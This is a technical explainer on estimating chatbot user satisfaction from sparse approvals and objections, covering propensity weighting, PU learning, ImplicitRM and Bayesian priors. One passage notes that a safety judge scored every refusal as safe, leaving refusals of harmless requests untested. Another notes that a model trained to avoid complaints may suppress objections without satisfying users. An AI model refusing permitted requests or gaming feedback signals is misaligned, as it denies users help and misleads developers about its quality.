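estimated q = average prediction + sum of ((verdict − prediction) / propensity) over the reported answers / number of answers

A verdict is 1 for an approval and 0 for an objection. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right.

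For example, a chatbot might give 5,000 answers about programming and 5,000 in casual chat. It satisfies 80% of the programmers and 90% of the chatters, or 85% overall. Programmers give feedback on 5% of answers and chatters on 1%, whether or not they are satisfied. The developer receives 200 approvals and 50 objections from programmers, and 45 approvals and 5 objections from chatters.

Suppose the developer predicts 70% satisfaction for every answer, which is too low, but knows the propensities. The programmers' reports add (200 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.7) / 0.05 = 500 satisfied users to that prediction, and the chatters' reports add (45 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.7) / 0.01 = 1,000. Those 1,500 users are 15% of the total, so the estimate rises from 70% to 85%.

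Now suppose the predictions are right but the developer thinks chatters report 2% of the time. The correction for chatters is (45 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.9) / 0.02, which is zero for any propensity. The correction for programmers is also zero, so the estimate is still 85%.

This second safeguard works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same kind report equally often, which they don't in the running example. Suppose the developer correctly predicts 90% satisfaction but assumes that a is 0.5% instead of 1%. The approvals add 90 × 0.1 / 0.005 = 1,800 satisfied users and the objections subtract 50 × 0.9 / 0.05 = 900, so the estimate rises to 99%. The correct prediction doesn't prevent this error because the reports don't represent everyone who received that kind of answer. Self-normalised weighting with the same mistake gives 95%, which is closer to the true 90%.

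### Learning from approvals and silence

The weighting described so far needs both approvals and objections. A log of hearts or copied answers records only approvals, and the users who stayed silent are a mix of satisfied and dissatisfied. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled (PU) data.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proposed a simple correction. A reward model that counts silence as objection learns qa, so the developer can divide its scores by a:

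estimated q for an answer = score / a

If a is 1%, scores of 0.9% and 0.8% become 90% and 80%. This assumes that approvals are a random sample of satisfied cases, so that a is the same for every answer. If the developer wrongly thinks a is 2%, the estimates are 45% and 40%, which are half what they should be but still in the right order.

Elkan and Noto also showed how to estimate a without a survey. The developer sets aside some approved answers before training and averages the model's scores for them. If all users would like every approved answer, q is 1 for each of these answers, so their average score is a.

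Chatbot users disagree too much for this method to work well. Suppose half the answers satisfy 90% of users and half satisfy 80%. The approved answers then have an average score of about 0.85%, and dividing each answer's score by that average gives estimated satisfaction rates of about 106% and 94%. These estimates are too high because ordinary disagreement lowers the average score, which the method uses as the reporting rate.

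Another method, unbiased PU learning, corrects the training data instead of the scores. It first labels all 10,000 answers as objections. Then, for each approval, it adds 1/a examples labelled as approval and removes the same number labelled as objection. With 90 approvals and a at 1%, this leaves the equivalent of 9,000 approvals and 1,000 objections. The usual formula uses q instead of a, but the developer can calculate either from the other because they know that qa is 0.9%. The developer therefore needs to know what share of users are satisfied overall to train the model.

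Both methods fail when *a* varies between answers. In the earlier example of a tenant whose heating is broken, half of satisfied readers copied the ready-made letter, but only 5% copied the advice about which office to contact. Dividing both scores by the same number leaves the worse answer ahead. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods for such cases either have to estimate a separate propensity for each example or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise.

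### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues designed a method called ImplicitRM to estimate those separate propensities from the log itself. It assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act, which divides them into four groups:

| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to act | Copies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
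| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A developer can recognise only the positive and active users. ImplicitRM estimates how likely everyone else is to belong to each of the other groups. It uses two small neural networks on top of the same frozen language model. One estimates p, the chance that a user likes an answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that a user is inclined to act on it. Training repeats these steps:

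1. The two networks estimate p and t for each answer in a batch.
2. The method puts every copied answer in the positive and active group. For an uncopied answer, it calculates the probability of the other three groups. The chance that the user liked the answer without copying it, for instance, is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).
3. An update moves the preference network's estimates towards the resulting probability that the user liked the answer, and the propensity network's estimates towards the probability that the user was inclined to act.

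If p is 60% and t is 50%, the chance that a user liked an uncopied answer is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. ImplicitRM therefore trains on that answer as 43% approval, whereas the naive method would count it as a definite objection.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated answers. HelpSteer rates helpfulness, UltraFeedback overall quality and PKU-SafeRLHF the severity of harm. They simulated missing feedback by hiding labels and measured how well each method predicted the full set. R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

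| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: silence counts as objection | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Unbiased PU learning | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Best existing method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation did badly partly because they need explicit objections. To use them, the researchers had to label silence as objection, which is the mistake that PU methods try to avoid. ImplicitRM beat the best existing method by much less than it beat the naive one.

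They also used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies for 20 steps. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged what share of each policy's answers to risky requests were safe:

| Policy and test | Naive | Best of three existing methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 84% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, StrongReject | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildGuardMix | 77% | 84% | 88% |
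| Qwen3 4B, HarmBench | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B, StrongReject | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3 4B, WildGuardMix | 81% | 87% | 90% |

The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would score 100%. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the policies refused harmless requests. Such refusals became a problem for WildReward when its developers corrected the labels on refusals.

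To find out which parts of ImplicitRM mattered, the researchers tested two reduced versions. The better one scored 0.24, 0.45 and 0.68 on the three datasets, and the other scored 0.22, 0.39 and 0.65. According to the paper's table, the better version accounted for satisfied users who stay silent but not for differences in propensity, and the other did the reverse. The paper's text swaps these descriptions.

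Either way, something other than the correction, such as different training settings, may account for much of ImplicitRM's advantage. A version that ignores satisfied silent users has to label every uncopied answer as an objection, so by the paper's formulas its preference network has the same training objective as the naive method. Yet it scored at least 0.39 on UltraFeedback, where the naive method scored 0.15.

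### Can copying reveal what people like?

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one they would use if they knew every user's preference. But the proof assumes the estimated group probabilities are correct, and those probabilities depend on p, which the preference network is supposed to learn.

The log isn't enough to determine the correct probabilities, because the chance that a user copies an answer is the product pt. If 30% of users copy the landlord letter, p and t could be 60% and 50%, 90% and 33%, or 30% and 100%. Each pair predicts the same log, so more data won't show which is right.

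ImplicitRM's updates can't distinguish between these pairs either. Suppose it currently estimates that 60% of users like the letter and that 50% of those users copy it. The update counts the 30% of users who copied the letter as liking it, along with 43% of the other 70%. That makes 60% in total, so p doesn't change. If the estimates start at 90% and 33%, the same calculation gives 90%.

For the landlord answers, the wrong pair can also reverse the ranking:

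| Explanation | Letter: like it, then copy it | Advice: like it, then copy it |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 60%, 50% | 90%, 5% |
| Another explanation of the same log | 90%, 33% | 50%, 9% |

The equations don't determine which network estimates preference, because swapping p and t leaves the predicted copying rate unchanged, and the two networks have the same design and equivalent training objectives. Their starting values and the way they generalise between similar texts may lead them to different results, but the developer can't tell from either which result is right.

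One way to correct for missing feedback is to add an assumption, such as that an answer's format affects only whether people copy it and its content affects only whether they like it. That assumption would be wrong for anyone who likes an answer because its format is convenient.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because they simulated the missing feedback instead of taking it from a real log. Satisfied users were always inclined to act, and dissatisfied users were inclined to act half the time. The researchers then hid or restored approvals at random until a chosen share remained, so every satisfied user seems to have had the same chance of reporting. Elkan and Noto's method handles that case by dividing by a single number, and with enough data even the naive method would rank the answers correctly. The naive method's scores would still be too low, which reduces its R-squared.

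*CharacterFlywheel* found that in real logs from Meta's chatbots, the ratio of approvals to objections varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict users' reactions from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer. A convincing test of ImplicitRM would need real clicks and a random sample of users who had said whether they liked the answers.

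### Learning from objections alone

These methods can also work with a log that contains only objections. The developer swaps the labels, so that the objections become the confirmed cases and silence remains a mixture. A reward model that counts silence as approval learns 1 − (1 − q)b, so:

estimated q for an answer = 1 − (1 − score) / b

In the running example the score is 99.5%. Dividing the remaining 0.5% by 5% gives 10% dissatisfied, so q is 90%.

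To convert ImplicitRM, the developer trains the first network to estimate the chance that a user dislikes an answer, and the second to estimate the chance that a dissatisfied user objects. The four groups stay the same, except that only users who are both dissatisfied and inclined to act are visible. The chance that a user who didn't object was dissatisfied is:

(1 − q)(1 − b) / (1 − (1 − q)b)

With q at 90% and b at 5%, the estimated chance of dissatisfaction is 9.5%. The reward is 1 minus this chance, so each answer without an objection counts as 90.5% approval.

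The converted method has the same weakness. A chatbot that satisfies 90% of users would receive 50 objections per 10,000 answers if 5% of the dissatisfied users objected. The log would show the same rate if the chatbot satisfied 99.5% of users and every dissatisfied user objected, or if it satisfied 50% and only 1% of the dissatisfied users objected.

It also assumes that every objection is justified. That is reasonable for users, who presumably know whether they are dissatisfied, but not for AI critics. The critic in the earlier example objected to 240 out of 1,000 outputs when only 100 were faulty. Dividing 240 by its detection rate of 60% gives an estimate of 400 faulty outputs. The correction for judge scores avoids this mistake because it accounts for the false-alarm rate.

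### Starting from a guess about reporting rates

A developer who can't measure a and b can also specify plausible values and use a statistical model to combine that guess with the data. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this at the technology company Cisco. They grouped answers from UltraFeedback into 18 topics and treated users as satisfied with an answer if GPT-4 scored it 7 or more out of 10. They simulated thumbs ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to report as satisfied users.

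The true approval rate was 62.5%, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were approvals. Weighting by topic raised the estimate only to 38%, because it corrected for differences between topics but not between satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic. Four models with little information about reporting rates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. A fifth model used a prior in which a was probably around 7% and b probably around 2.5 times a. It estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

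This last model's errors ranged from 4 to 13 points across several strengths of bias. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users reported equally often, the model corrected for a bias that didn't exist, and its error was 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the uncorrected ratings.

The starting guess was also unusually good. The simulation drew each topic's a uniformly between 2% and 12%, a range with an average of exactly 7%. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated the guess to the simulation. They argue that developers can get similar guesses from their own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by provisionally assuming that q is about 50%.

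In the running example, that assumption leads to a wrong estimate. The developer sees thumbs-up on 0.9% of answers and thumbs-down on 0.5%. Assuming that half the users are satisfied makes a 1.8% and b 1%, and putting these rates into the weighting formula gives a q of 50%, which is the same figure the developer assumed. A wide range around the guess would make the estimate less certain, but the data wouldn't move it towards the true 90%.

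Guesses about reporting rates taken from other products can be just as misleading. On eBay, about 99% of buyers' ratings were positive. Assuming that dissatisfied buyers reported 2.5 times as often as satisfied ones would raise the estimated approval rate to 99.6%, but Dellarocas and Wood estimated it at 79%. Morandi and Viswanathan advise developers to check how much the result changes with different plausible guesses, and to compare it with a small set of labelled answers.

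### What replications reveal about unpublished studies

Researchers who study publication bias have an even harder problem, because they often don't know how many studies went unpublished. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017; published in the American Economic Review in 2019) still gives two ways to estimate how much more likely some results are to be published than others.

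Their selection model has three parts: the true effects that studies in a field are looking for, the random error in each study's result, and the chance of publication, p(x), which depends on the result x. Among published studies of an effect θ, the chance of seeing the result x is:

(chance of getting x when the effect is θ) × p(x) / (average chance of publication when the effect is θ)

One way to estimate p(x) is to use replications, in which researchers repeat published studies and report the results whatever they are. If an original study and its replication are the same size, and journals haven't filtered the originals by result, the two are interchangeable. Pairs in which only the original is statistically significant should then be as common as pairs in which only the replication is. If there are instead 60 of the first kind and 2 of the second, significant results were about 30 times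 as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Andrews and Kasy extended this reasoning to replications of different sizes.

In 18 economics experiments, insignificant results were an estimated 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones. In 73 psychology studies, results that were not significant at the 10% level were an estimated 0.9% as likely to be published as those significant at the 5% level. The economics replicators had chosen each paper's most important significant finding, so the 2.9% figure reflects how likely a result was to become a headline finding as well as how likely it was to be published.

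The other method needs no replications. It assumes that small and large studies don't look for systematically different effects. Smaller studies have more random error, so their results should be more spread out around the same average. If small studies with insignificant results are scarce, selective publication is a likely reason. On the same economics experiments, this method gave a figure of 3.8%, close to the 2.9% from replications.

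Readers can use the estimates to correct individual studies. The 95% confidence intervals of 16 of the 18 economics results excluded zero before correction, but only 6 did afterward. In psychology, the number fell from 62 of 73 to 28. For studies of how minimum wages affect employment, correction reduced the estimated average effect from 0.041 to 0.018.

Both methods reveal only relative chances of publication. If journals published half as many results of every kind, the mix of published results would stay the same. The equivalent for chatbots is learning the ratio a/b but not a or b. This ratio is enough to correct an approval rate, because dividing the observed odds of approval by a/b gives the true odds.

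A developer could adapt the replication method by showing each rated answer to a second, similar user who must give a verdict. If each user has a 90% chance of liking any answer, the second user will object to about 9 of the 90 approved answers and approve about 45 of the 50 that drew objections. The ratio of 9 to 45 is one fifth, which equals a/b. The method works because the two kinds of disagreement would be equally common if the first users had reported approval and objection at the same rate.

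With so few disagreements, though, the estimate of a/b could easily be off by a factor of two, which puts q between about 81% and 95%. Asking 140 random users about their own answers would give an estimate of q with a margin of error of about 5 points. The replication method makes more sense in science, because researchers can't randomly sample unpublished studies without a list of them.

### What a small random sample supplies

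Each method needs different outside information:

| Method | Outside information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | a and b | They are right for each kind of answer |
| Doubly robust estimation | Correct propensities or correct predictions | Correct predictions are enough only if satisfied and dissatisfied users report equally often |
| PU learning from approvals | a, or the overall q | a is the same for every answer |
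| PU learning from objections | b, or the overall q | b is the same for every answer, and there are no false alarms |
| ImplicitRM | Something that separates liking an answer from acting on it | Group probabilities are correct |
| Model with a starting guess | Plausible ranges for a and b | The true rates are near the guess |
| Selection model | Replications, or studies of different sizes | Publication depends on the result but not otherwise on the true effect |

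For user feedback, a small random sample can supply most of this. If 865 randomly chosen users reply and 90% are satisfied, the margin of error is two percentage points. The developer already knows that 0.9% of all answers draw approvals and 0.5% draw objections. Together, these figures put a, the rate at which satisfied users approve, between 0.98% and 1.02%, and b, the rate at which dissatisfied users object, between about 4.2% and 6.3%. The estimate of b is less precise because it depends on the small share of users who are dissatisfied.

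The developer can then reuse these rates. If objections later fall from 50 to 25 per 10,000 answers and b hasn't changed, between 94% and 96% of users are now satisfied. But if the developer has trained the new version to avoid complaints, b may have fallen instead, and the corrected estimate would rise even though satisfaction hadn't. A new random sample after each major update would show which had happened.

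A sample can also show whether reporting varies between kinds of answer. Asking 100 readers of the landlord letter and 100 readers of the advice would give satisfaction rates of about 60% and 90%, with margins of error of 10 and 6 points, which is precise enough to rank the advice higher. No developer can sample every kind of answer, so a model has to estimate the reporting rates for the rest. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes recommender methods that learn propensities or predictions from a large set of volunteered ratings, then correct them with a few random ratings.
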